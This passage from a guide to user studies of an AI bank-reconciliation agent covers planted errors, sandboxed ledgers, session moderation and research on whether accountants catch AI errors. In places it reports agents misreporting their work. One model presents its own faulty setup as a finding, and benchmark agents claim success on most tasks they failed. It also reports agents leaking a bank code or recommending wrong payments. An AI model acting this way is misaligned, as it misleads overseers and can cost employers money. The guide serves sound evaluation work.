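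An earlier round, in October, had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centers (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got about as much context as a new hire, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt with no human help. The score was the share of rubric items that the work met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), and the rubric listed the points on which Epoch would judge an employee. The leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

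In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch's staff knew enough about such experiments to recognize the faulty setup, but a reader unfamiliar with them might have believed the finding. Similarly, the accountant in the March session recognized a false match because she remembered the phone call.

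Epoch's results come from a few tasks at one organization, and its staff chose them. They dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. That is reasonable for tracking what AI can't yet do, but it makes the average lower than it would be across all of Epoch's work. In an earlier trial, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done and openly favored their own work. Accountants who choose which month's records to bring may likewise favor a tidy month, so the research team should choose.

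The team should also let participants prepare their files as they would at work. Microsoft's Excel feature accepts only two structured tables, so someone has to tidy the data first. If a researcher does it, the study may miss problems that customers will have.

Participants' own records have other drawbacks. One accountant's month may have thirty awkward lines and another's none, which makes it hard to tell a careless reviewer from one with a difficult ledger. Confidentiality usually prevents the team from sharing the records with outside researchers, so they can't check the results. A closed month already has an answer for every line, but some of the answers may be wrong.

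### Synthetic records

Whoever writes a synthetic ledger decides which payment settles which invoice, so the team knows the correct answer. The team can also give the same file to every participant, reuse it whenever the model changes, and publish it.

Exact answers also let software check what an agent did, regardless of what it reports. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* ranks agents on office tasks that involve several apps, and a task counts as complete only if every check passes. In one analysis of older models, the agents reported success on 72% to 91% of the tasks they failed, depending on the model.

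Running an agent several times on the same ledger can also expose inconsistency that a single run would miss. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* summarizes a TechCrunch report on ShellBench, a benchmark that runs each task three times under identical conditions. GPT-6 Astra scored highest but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

Synthetic records contain only the difficulties their makers imagined. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a related criticism of three benchmarks meant to represent valuable digital work. Their tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job.

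Test makers can add disorder deliberately. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark for tax work, has 50 test environments with 1,789 files, including conflicting records and incomplete instructions. In one example, a client who has moved out of her condo asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that she would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on either date. But it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. A test includes a realistic trap like this only if someone thinks to add it.

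Microsoft used synthetic records to test bank reconciliation assist, a feature of Business Central, its accounting and management software for smaller companies. The feature compares dates, amounts and descriptions to find matches for bank lines that the software's fixed rules couldn't match. For example, it can match a single payment to several invoices. For lines that still have no match, it suggests a ledger account, so a payment to "Fuel Stop 24" might go to transportation.

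Microsoft says in its *FAQ for bank account reconciliation assist with Copilot* that it tested the feature on combinations of synthetic bank transactions, accounts and ledger entries. These covered typical variations and the limits of each field, in different languages, as well as use by bad actors. Microsoft then compared the feature's performance with manual reconciliation of the same data.

For the Excel feature, Microsoft describes studies that gathered finance professionals' experiences and suggestions. These were better suited than the Business Central test to finding out what confused people, but that test could count wrong matches. Microsoft gives no results from either, so we can't tell which found more problems.

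Even thorough variation of each field can miss problems that arise from the relationship between records. In the March session, both amounts were ordinary, and the problem arose because they were equal. Microsoft may have included such cases, but it doesn't mention them in its description.

### Planted errors

If an accountant reports no errors, either the agent made none or the accountant missed them. The team can tell which by planting a known number of errors. The detection rate is the number of planted errors the accountant notices divided by the number planted.

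An error planted in the source records, such as a duplicate invoice, tests the agent, while one planted in the agent's finished report tests the reviewer. The agent may handle the same source error correctly in one run and badly in the next, so to give every participant the same mistakes, the team can save one run and edit the mistakes into its report.

The best planted errors copy mistakes the agent made in earlier runs. Invented errors may be too obvious. For example, nearly everyone will notice a total that is ten times too large, which will inflate the detection rate. Too many errors in a short file will also inflate it by making participants suspicious.

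A false match can also leave a clue elsewhere in the report. If the agent applies one customer's payment to another's invoice, the paying customer's own invoice stays on the unmatched list, where an accountant may wonder why it is still open. If both customers have paid the same amount and the agent swaps their payments, neither invoice stays on the list and the error is harder to notice. The team should decide which of these errors it wants to test.

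Before the study, someone who didn't plant the errors should reconcile the file using only the documents participants will have. This shows whether each planted error can be found, and it may reveal others the team made by accident.

The team could instead plant errors in a copy of each participant's own ledger, which would measure how well participants catch errors in records they know. But it would have to devise different errors for each ledger, so the results would be harder to compare, and a planted error might end up in the real ledger.

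### Building an answer key from a closed month

The accountant's original reconciliation is the first draft of the answer key. The month should be old enough for customers and suppliers to have complained about mistakes, but recent enough for the accountant to remember it.

First, the team has to recover the ledger as it stood before the reconciliation. While closing the month, the accountant will have added missing bank fees and corrected wrong entries, and the software may have marked which lines match. An agent that received this version would already have some of the answers. A backup from before the close is ideal. Without one, the team has to reverse the later entries and remove the marks.

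A second accountant then reconciles the month independently, without seeing the original reconciliation or the agent's output. This includes recalculating the balances. Suppose, in an invented example, that the bank statement ends at $52,000. Payments of $3,000 haven't yet left the account, and a deposit of $1,000 hasn't yet arrived. The ledger shows $50,040 because nobody has recorded a $40 bank fee. The two sides should agree after these adjustments:

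- **Bank:** $52,000 − $3,000 + $1,000 = $50,000
- **Ledger:** $50,040 − $40 = $50,000

The two totals agree, but this doesn't prove that every match is right. If two customers each paid $1,200 and someone swapped their payments, both totals would still be $50,000. So the team also has to compare the two reconciliations line by line.

Where the two accountants disagree, the team should check the source documents, such as the supplier's invoice or the customer's note of which invoices a payment covers. Sometimes an unwritten rule explains the disagreement. The key should then follow that rule, since any other result would be wrong for that company, but the team should record that the agent had no access to it, because the remedy may be to ask customers for such rules during setup.

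If the participant's books turn out to be wrong, the team corrects the answer key and records the original answer and the evidence against it. The agent then gets credit for correctly disagreeing with the books, but not for repeating the participant's mistake. If the documents don't establish the right answer for a line, the team should exclude that line from the error rate and report how many it left out.

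The agent may also find a mistake that both accountants missed, so after the run another accountant should review each line where the agent differs from the key, without knowing which answer came from the agent. The reviewer should also check a random sample of the lines where the agent and the key agree. Checking only the disagreements would favor the agent, because changes to the key could turn the agent's apparent errors into correct answers, while mistakes it shares with the key would stay hidden.

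People should make these judgments, because a language model that graded the reconciliation might make the same mistakes as the agent.

### Permission and safe copies

An accountant can agree to take part in a study but usually can't authorize the use of the employer's records, so the developer also needs the employer's written permission. An outside accounting firm may in turn need permission from the client whose books it keeps. The agreement should state which records the study will use, who will see them, whether they will go to an outside model provider, and when the developer will delete them. It should also prohibit training on the records unless the employer has separately agreed to it.

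The participant agreement needs a separate clause on mistakes in the books, because the team may discover an error that affects a tax return or embarrasses the participant. Everyone should know beforehand who will be told about such an error. Otherwise, some accountants will be reluctant to bring records from a difficult month.

The developer should collect as little data as the test needs, perhaps one bank account for one month, without payroll. Replacing names with codes protects customers, but it can also remove details that the agent needs to match payments and the accountant needs to recognize them. Shortening long reference numbers would hide the Excel fault that Microsoft warns about, in which the last digits turn to zeros. The researchers could leave the original records on the employer's computers and copy only the line number, type and size of each error. Screen recordings need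 the same care because they can capture the data that the researchers agreed not to copy.

Test files should never contain passwords or access codes. UA.News reports that in one ShellBench task, agents failed to recognize and conceal a confidential code for bank uploads in 18.6% of attempts. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. A similar mistake during a study could cost the participant's employer money.

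The agent should therefore work on a copy of the ledger, with no access to the live one. The team should disconnect the copy from the bank and tax filing, and redirect outgoing email to a test mailbox, where the researchers can read what the agent would have sent. The agent can still post entries to the copy, since participants have to check its postings. The team should enforce these restrictions through the software and the agent's permissions, because an agent may ignore an instruction not to pay anyone. Before the first session, someone should try to post to the live ledger, make a payment and send an email, to confirm that the restrictions work.

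Business Central has a partial safeguard of this kind. Microsoft says the software doesn't save suggested matches until the user chooses to keep them. A live ledger still wouldn't be safe for a study, because a participant who overlooked a false match would save it.

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 has additional rules for some tests. Article 60 covers tests of certain high-risk systems outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, including systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The developer needs an approved test plan and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Article 61 requires informed consent before anyone takes part. Participants must know the purpose and expected length of the test and that they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason.

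Under the Act as adopted, both articles apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many obligations for high-risk systems, but not these two articles. Developers should check the latest version of the Act before a test.

An agent that only reconciles a company's accounts isn't one of the high-risk systems that Article 60 covers, and a session with a copied ledger arguably takes place in a simulated environment. The two articles therefore wouldn't normally apply to such a study, but they could if the agent also assessed individual customers' credit. Either way, data protection law applies if the records identify people.

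### Materials for the invented study

In the invented study, each of the 16 accountants brings the records for one closed month, with about 200 bank lines each, or about 3,200 in all. The researchers choose the month, and the team builds an answer key for each ledger. These records show what the agent gets wrong in real books.

Each accountant also reviews the same synthetic file, which contains a saved run of the agent with six planted errors. Some of the agent's journal entries are still waiting for approval. Others are marked as approved by a fictional colleague, so that participants can check what the agent posted.

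| Planted error (invented study) | How a participant could find it |
|---|---|
| The agent matches a payment to another customer's invoice for the same amount | The bank statement names the payer |
| The agent matches one payment to the wrong group of invoices, which has the same total | The customer's payment note lists the right ones |
| A proposed entry puts a March cost in April | The supplier's invoice shows the date of the work |
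| A proposed entry treats a customer's advance payment as income already earned | The order shows a later delivery date |
| An approved entry is in the ledger twice | The ledger shows both copies |
| The agent reports posting an approved entry that isn't in the ledger | The ledger has no such entry |

The first two errors test whether accountants review the matches, the next two whether they check proposed entries, and the last two whether they open the ledger. Because everyone reviews the same file, the team can compare how many errors the junior and senior accountants notice, which it couldn't do fairly with 16 different ledgers.

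## Running the session

The researchers want to see how accountants treat the agent's output when nobody interrupts them, and to know why. Asking why can change what an accountant does next, so the session plan has to separate observation from most of the questions.

### A two-hour plan

In the invented study, each of the 16 accountants has one two-hour session with a moderator, the researcher who runs it.

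| Time (invented study) | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:10 | Consent and setup | The accountant signs the consent form and gets the introduction to the agent that a new customer would get |
| 0:10–0:20 | Normal procedure | She shows how she reconciled her last month without the agent |
| 0:20–0:50 | Silent review | She works through the synthetic file, with its six planted errors, until she would be willing to close the month |
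| 0:50–0:55 | Break | The moderator doesn't discuss the file |
| 0:55–1:05 | Agent task | She gives the agent the records from her own closed month |
| 1:05–1:25 | Review of the output | She checks the result, thinking aloud |
| 1:25–1:50 | Interview | She goes through a short checklist, then the moderator asks about each problem |
| 1:50–2:00 | Debrief | The moderator discloses the planted errors |

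Researchers can compare what a participant does in the session with how she normally does the task. If an accountant never opens supplier invoices at work, the researchers shouldn't blame the agent when she doesn't open them in the session.

The participant reviews the synthetic file before her own records because talking about mistakes in her own books would put her on guard. The drawback is that she sees the file while the agent is still new to her, when she is likely to be most careful.

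The team should try the plan on one or two other accountants first. If 30 minutes is too short, errors on lines the accountants didn't reach will look like errors they missed. While the participating accountant reviews her own records, a second researcher compares the agent's output with the answer key, so the moderator has a list of disagreements in time for the interview.

A validation study would need a longer gap after the introduction. The FDA wants time to pass between training and testing because people forget what they have learned. It accepts an hour in some cases and recommends a day or more in others.

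### What to record

A recording of the screen and the conversation shows what the accountant did, but not everything the agent did. The team should also save:

- the version of the agent and its model, with its instructions, settings and available tools
- every tool call (a request to other software, such as a search of the ledger) and its result
- the report exactly as the accountant saw it
- copies of the ledger from before and after the session
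- each match or entry that the accountant accepted, changed or rejected, and the documents she opened.

Comparing the two copies of the ledger reveals the final changes to the records, whatever the agent's summary reports.

Detailed session records matter most after the developer fixes a problem. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) showed records of tests on a shopping assistant to four practitioners who evaluate AI systems. One asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. The researchers recommend recording the versions of all the AI systems involved, which parts of a finding came from software, and what the human changed. Because results can vary between runs, the team should also keep the record of the original run.

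### Thinking aloud or working in silence

*Talking About Thinking Aloud* distinguishes two versions of the think-aloud technique. In the traditional version, the moderator stays almost silent while the participant talks. In the interactive version, the moderator also asks questions along the way, which the paper defends as appropriate in some situations.

In formative studies, the FDA allows participants to talk as they work and the moderator to stop them to discuss a problem, since the aim is still to improve the design. In a validation study, the results have to apply to real use, so the FDA considers thinking aloud unacceptable because it doesn't reflect how people use a device.

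The same objection applies to accountants. An accountant who has to explain why a match is right may open the invoice just to find a reason, and notice an error she would have missed in her normal work. Talking could also distract her from an error she would otherwise have noticed. Either effect would distort the detection rate, so the invented study measures it only in the silent review.

The moderator can also ask the participant for her reasons afterwards. In the protocol of *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that flags manipulation by chatbots, the moderator said nothing during the conversation but noted moments to return to. The moderator then asked what the participant thought the assistant had been trying to achieve, before scrolling back through the transcript and stopping at points such as the first flag. An accountant could review her own screen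 recording in the same way. However, she may not remember why she skipped a line, and may offer a sensible reason that she didn't have at the time.

### Free comments first, then a checklist

The problems participants report also depend on whether someone tells them what to look for. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) studied this in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* with ten scientists and engineers recruited through NASA's Langley Research Center. Each chose three papers they had written and composed twelve questions about them. A system built on a language model answered the questions. In a two-hour session, the experts first read the answers and commented aloud on anything wrong, then applied a checklist of 34 questions about specific types of error.

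| Type of error | Experts who reported it in free comments | Experts who reported it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Getting details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Inventing page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Inventing citation details, such as authors or dates | 1 | 8 |

The checklist added little where most experts had already found a problem. It had the largest effect on invented citation details, although the paper's table counts eight experts there and its text names only five. The experts probably knew enough to spot these errors, since the answers concerned their own papers, but only one had set out to check the citations. Another noticed a false citation because it got the expert's own name wrong. An accountant who knows her customers well may likewise miss a duplicate posting if she doesn't think to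 check the ledger.

The experts had to comment freely before seeing the checklist, because otherwise they might have looked only for what was on it. Their comments revealed errors that the checklist didn't cover, including invented equations and false technical details.

It's unclear how much the checklist helped, because no group reread the answers without it. Rereading alone may account for some of the later finds. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted experts rather than errors, so their results don't give a detection rate. The system used a small, older model, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how often current agents fail.

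The experts found 34 questions tiring. For a reconciliation, five or six questions might be enough, such as whether every bank line appears in the report and whether the ledger contains each posted entry. Errors that accountants find by answering these questions help the developer, but they don't count towards the detection rate.

### Assigned tasks and free tasks

The team can assign tasks or let participants choose their own. Assigned tasks ensure that everyone attempts the critical ones, while free choice reveals uses that the developer didn't expect. The team can also assign a goal and let participants choose the content.

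Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, did this with 31 people and two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. In a one-hour video session, each participant had 20 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn from a set of three:

- plan a three-day holiday
- make slides for a ten-minute talk
- decide how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development.

Participants chose their own destinations, topics and goals, so that they would care about the result.

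Most participants completed the tasks reasonably well, but the researchers had picked tasks they knew the agents could do. The sessions still exposed five problems. Participants couldn't tell what an agent could do or what it needed from them. They were reluctant to give passwords or leave decisions to a system they didn't yet trust. They had few ways to steer an agent once it had started. The volume of text overwhelmed some of them. The agents also often failed to detect that they were stuck.

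Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many of its users didn't realize anything had gone wrong. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. The interviewer asked participants what they thought was happening but didn't tell them how to continue. Explaining the problem at that point would have hidden their confusion.

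The participants rated generously. Operator often got stuck while making slides, yet its average usability score for that task was about 70 out of 100. Shome and colleagues suggest that novelty may partly explain the praise.

All the participants were new to agents, though most used chatbots often, and the researchers sought people from a range of occupations rather than people who did the tasks professionally. A holiday plan also can't be checked against a correct answer. Developers can use the study to decide what to watch for, but not to estimate how often accountants would overlook a failed posting. Operator has since become part of ChatGPT, so the agents have changed too.

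The accountants do an assigned task with the synthetic file and a freer one with a month of their own books, where they can instruct the agent however they like. In both, the moderator should state the goal without listing the checks, so that the accountant decides what needs checking. For example, the moderator could say "Reconcile this month and tell me when you'd be ready to close it" instead of "Check these matches for errors", which tells the accountant what to check.

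### Automatic error flags

A developer could have software flag suspicious lines for participants, which would save time and might reveal more errors. But participants might end up reviewing the flags instead of the work.

Park and colleagues asked 71 students to make a shopping assistant fail, once with AI help and once without, for 12 minutes each time. The AI helper suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With this help, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%.

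Much of what the students wrote matched the software's judgment. When the software flagged a failure, the students gave it the same category 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without edits. Some students said the flags caught problems they would have missed, and others said the software flagged harmless replies.

The software flagged 275 of the 310 attacks made with AI help, but the students judged only 51 of the 310 successful, so they didn't accept every flag. No independent expert judged the conversations, so it is unclear whether the students or the software were right. Part of the rise in success could have come from students becoming more willing to count an attack as successful.

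In a finance study, participants should finish their own review before they see any flags, unless the agent will also show flags to customers, since the flags are then part of the product. In that case, the test file should include unflagged errors and correct lines that are flagged, to show whether accountants still check the file themselves instead of relying on the flags.

### How a moderator causes false results

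A moderator who knows where the planted errors are can make an agent look safer by hinting at them. Leaning forward when the accountant reaches a false match may be enough. The simplest protection is to keep the list of errors from the moderator until after the silent review, when a second researcher can hand it over.

Moderators find it harder to resist rescuing participants, because it feels rude to let someone struggle. Suppose an accountant can't find the posted entries and the moderator points to the right menu. If the accountant then spots the duplicate, the notes will show a success that depended on the moderator's help. If the session can't continue without help, the moderator should give it and the team should record that task as a failure.

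Participants may also be unusually careful because someone is watching. The FDA warns that this can make a formative study underestimate problems. Introducing the session as a search for the agent's mistakes, or praising a participant for finding the first one, makes the effect worse. The moderator can say that the team is testing the software, not the accountant, and ask her to take as much care as she would at work. This won't remove the effect, so the study may still overstate how much accountants notice.

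The FDA recommends asking open, neutral questions in the interview, first about the product as a whole and then about each critical task. The moderator should ask about every observed error and about close calls, in which the participant nearly caused harm but recovered. The answers add to the researchers' observations but can't replace them.

| Moment | Good question | Bad question | What is wrong with it |
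|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is still running | "What do you think is happening now?" | "Did you see that it skipped the bank fees?" | It points out the error |
| The accountant asks whether a match is right | "What would you do at work?" | "Do you want to look at the invoice?" | It tells her where to look |
| She has accepted a false match, and the reviews are over | "How did you decide on this one?" | "Why didn't you check the payer's name?" | It blames her and supplies the answer |
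| The interview is ending | "How would you do this task next month?" | "You'd trust it with next month, wouldn't you?" | It asks for agreement |

If, during the review, the moderator asks "How did you decide on this one?" only about false matches, the accountant will soon learn that the question signals an error. The moderator should ask it about some correct matches too.

### When to stop the agent

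The agent works on a copy of the ledger, so the moderator can let most mistakes happen. If the agent proposes a duplicate entry, the moderator doesn't step in, because the session is testing whether the accountant will catch it.

The moderator must stop the agent if it tries to reach the live ledger, make a real payment or contact anyone outside the study, or if it starts to display a password or another company's records. A second researcher should watch the tool calls, because the moderator is busy with the participant and the agent may act within seconds. That researcher needs a control that cuts off the agent's access immediately. The team should record any such attempt as a safety failure, even if it caused no harm.

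Shome and colleagues let their interviewer step in when a participant tried to do the task outside the agent. In a finance study, though, stepping in could stop an accountant from checking a total in her own spreadsheet, which the researchers need to see.

### AI moderators

A language model can now conduct an interview by voice, at about a fifth of the cost of a human interviewer. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 139 AI interviews with 24 by professional moderators, all about buying windows and doors. The AI got answers of similar depth and covered more themes, but people sounded more engaged with a human.

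The AI moderator adapted its questions only to a transcript of what people said. It would have missed an accountant silently scrolling back to the same line three times, which may be the most important moment in the session. *Agentic Audio Moderator vs Human Moderator in Think-Aloud Usability Testing* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial closer to this setting, which compared how participants performed, what they said and what they thought of the moderator. A finance study would also need to compare how many planted errors participants found with each kind of moderator.

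AI interviewers can ask too little or too much. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) lists shallow follow-ups, repetitive questions and privacy concerns among their drawbacks. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an interviewer that sometimes probed too much, so its developers limited it to two follow-ups per question.

For now, a human should run the observed part of the session. An AI could conduct extra interviews about how accountants normally work, because there is less to watch and nothing to stop. If the AI handles financial records, the employer's permission must also cover that use.

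### The debrief

Before disclosing anything, the moderator asks whether the accountant suspected that the synthetic file contained deliberate errors. If she did, her detection rate may be too high, and the team should report how many participants said they suspected this.

The moderator then shows her all six planted errors and explains that the researchers put them there, because she may otherwise leave with a false idea of how often the agent fails. The consent form said the researchers would explain some details at the end, and she can now withdraw her results if she objects. The moderator also tells her about any real mistakes found in her own books, as the participant agreement provides. Finally, the moderator asks her not to discuss the planted errors until the last accountant has finished.

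## Whether professionals notice the agent's errors

When an agent matches a payment to the wrong invoice, the accountant may miss the error. She may also notice it but leave it in the books, perhaps because the agent's explanation reassures her or because fixing the match takes too long. Researchers should therefore separately count the errors the agent made, the errors the accountant noticed and the errors she corrected.

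Complaints are a poor substitute for these counts because they cover only the errors that people notice and don't show whether anyone corrected the books.

In a silent review, the researchers can count an error as noticed if the accountant rejects, changes or queries the line before the interview begins. After that, an accountant who is only then seeing the error may believe she had doubts about it all along. To count corrections, the researchers compare the ledger at the end of the review with the right answers. They should also count false alarms, which are correct lines that the accountant questions, because someone who queries every line will catch every error but the agent won't save her any work.

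### Planted errors in an expert review

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured both detection and false alarms using a system of the same name, which uses a language model to score teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first scored 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, without seeing the system's scores. They then saw those scores and the reasons for them, rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the system's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the system could be wrong but did not tell them about the planted errors.

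If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors. They also gave ratings that low to 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, and only 55% of those that were four points off, at the opposite end of the scale.

The experts had some advantages over an accountant at work. They had just scored the same videos themselves, and the researchers had removed any planted error that the experts couldn't verify from the video. But teaching quality is a matter of judgment, and the experts agreed only moderately with one another before they saw the system's scores. Accountants might do better because there is a definite answer to whether a payment belongs to a customer.

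The experts revised their own scores in 21% of cases when the system's score was a planted error and in 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad score without changing their own. But experts whose own scores were right should leave them alone, so the low revision rate doesn't show that they failed to correct errors. In a reconciliation, by contrast, the agent's match stands unless the accountant changes it.

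### Earlier experiments with spreadsheets

In a 1993 experiment described in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), participants found 56% of the errors in spreadsheets on average. Certified public accountants found slightly more than business students did, but experienced spreadsheet users found no more than inexperienced ones. Raymond Panko ran a similar experiment in 1999, in which individuals caught 63% of the errors, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016).

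*Thinking is Bad* (2008) points out that participants in these experiments examined every formula. In Panko's experiment, this took students about 45 minutes for a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas. An accountant who skims the matched lines and goes straight to the exceptions will probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

Whether professionals notice an error depends heavily on its type. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports detection rates near 90% only for typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas, and far lower rates for faulty logic and omissions. An agent can make an omission even harder to notice by filling the gap. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors compared agents' records of audit work with records that auditors had completed. One recurring error was that agents filled in items they should have left open. For example, a procedure called for transactions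 from after the year-end, which nobody had supplied, and an agent documented work on the current year's transactions instead. A reconciliation agent might similarly match a payment that it should have left unmatched, and the reviewer would see a completed line instead of an open item to investigate.

A detection rate depends on which errors the researchers plant. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) argues that to plant errors well, researchers need to know which types occur, how often, and how visible they are. It also argues that earlier spreadsheet experiments hadn't met this standard. Its own experiment used 97 mistakes that people had made while building 44 spreadsheets.

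### Professionals given faulty AI advice

Recent experiments in accounting have mostly measured how far people trust AI, rather than whether they notice its errors. Gies Business (2026), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes two experiments on how auditors use advice that specialists prepared with AI. Auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate discounted good advice. Wisconsin School of Business' *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) covers research on how financial executives respond when their auditors use AI. Holmstrom and Peters come closer in *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, which proposes to test whether automation harms auditors' judgment on a later task. Trials with teachers and doctors provide better evidence of how often professionals let AI errors through.

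In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, and randomly labeled the score as a person's or an AI system's. The participants were more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. They were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand if they thought AI had given it. Since only the label differed, error-detection rates from older experiments, in which people checked other people's spreadsheets, may overstate how many errors people would catch in an agent's work.

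An experiment with 27 radiologists found a much larger effect of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

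Other medical studies seem more reassuring, partly because they use a different denominator. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without AI. Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting the model's error in only 12 of 5,264 AI-assisted observations (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists lost accuracy this way in about one in ten of the observations where it was wrong. The count of 12 also leaves out cases that the pathologist would have got wrong without AI.

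*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that wrong advice overturned a correct first judgment in 38 of 560 assessments by medical experts, about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so wrong advice must have overturned correct judgments at a higher rate than that. A developer should report separately how often the agent errs and what share of its errors people accept. The product of the two can be small just because the agent is usually right, and it can grow when a customer uses the agent on harder tasks.

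People can also distrust an answer without improving their own. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* had physicians diagnose real cases, then try again after seeing a language model's answer. When that answer was biased, they tended to give it low ratings, yet their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse. The estimates are very imprecise, but they are a reason to record what participants do as well as what they think of the output.

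There is some evidence that professionals do better on their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked for automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite evidence against it. Nine of the studies it reviewed found this bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks that matched their jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The radiologists are an exception, although the advice they received was wrong unusually often and the product was imaginary.

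If familiarity helps, accountants may catch more errors in their own ledgers than in a fictional company's. A study using synthetic files would then underestimate how often accountants catch errors in practice. A researcher's presence would tend to raise the estimate, but the two effects may not cancel out.

### The detection rate in the invented study

In the invented study, 16 accountants each review work containing the same six planted errors, which gives 96 chances to notice an error. They do so 43 times, a detection rate of 45%. The team should also report the rate for each error, because 45% could mean that nearly everyone notices the duplicate posting and hardly anyone notices the false match. The 96 chances also aren't independent, since an inattentive accountant can miss all six errors.

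The result also lowers the chance of finding an unknown problem. By the discovery formula, 16 participants had an 81% chance of revealing a problem that each had a one-in-ten chance of exposing. Suppose now that 10% of participants meet a problem but only 45% of those notice it. Each participant then has a 4.5% chance of revealing it (0.10 × 0.45), and the chance that at least one of the 16 does so is:

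1 − (1 − 0.045)^16 ≈ 52%

So if the study relies on what participants notice, it is about as likely to miss the problem as to find it. This assumes the problem is about as easy to notice as the average planted error.

The answer keys for the participants' own ledgers mostly solve the problem of unnoticed errors. A researcher who compares the agent's output with the key finds the error even if the accountant missed it, which brings the chance of discovery back to 81%. The study still needs participants, because researchers can't tell from the key whether a customer would have caught the error.

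### Estimating the errors nobody noticed

An answer key takes a lot of work to make, and a developer may not have one for every ledger. Without one, the developer can roughly estimate the number of errors in an output by having two people review it separately and comparing what they find. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake: they mark some, release them, and count how many of the marked fish turn up in a later catch.

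In another invented example, one reviewer finds 20 errors and a colleague finds 15. Ten errors appear on both lists. The colleague therefore found half of the first reviewer's 20. If the colleague also found half of all the errors, the 15 are half of a total of 30:

20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the reviewers found 25 different errors (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain that neither saw.

The estimate is usually too low because the same errors tend to be hard for everyone to spot. Suppose the output also contains ten false matches that look perfect unless someone opens the customer's payment note, and neither reviewer opens it. The two lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 30, but the true total is 40. When both reviewers find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, the large overlap between their lists makes them look more thorough than they were.

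*Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that individuals in Panko's spreadsheet experiment detected 63% of errors, while groups of three detected 83%. If three people each caught 63% of errors independently, together they would miss only about 5% (0.37³). The groups missed 17%, more than three times as many, as one would expect if some errors were hard for all three members to detect.

The estimate can also be too high. If the reviewers divide the file between them, or concentrate on different parts, few errors will appear on both lists even when the reviewers have found nearly all of them. Each reviewer should check the whole output, and a third person should remove false alarms from both lists before anyone calculates the estimate.

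### What people do after they see errors

Noticing an error may change how someone uses the agent afterwards. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults, who weren't chosen for their profession. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success.

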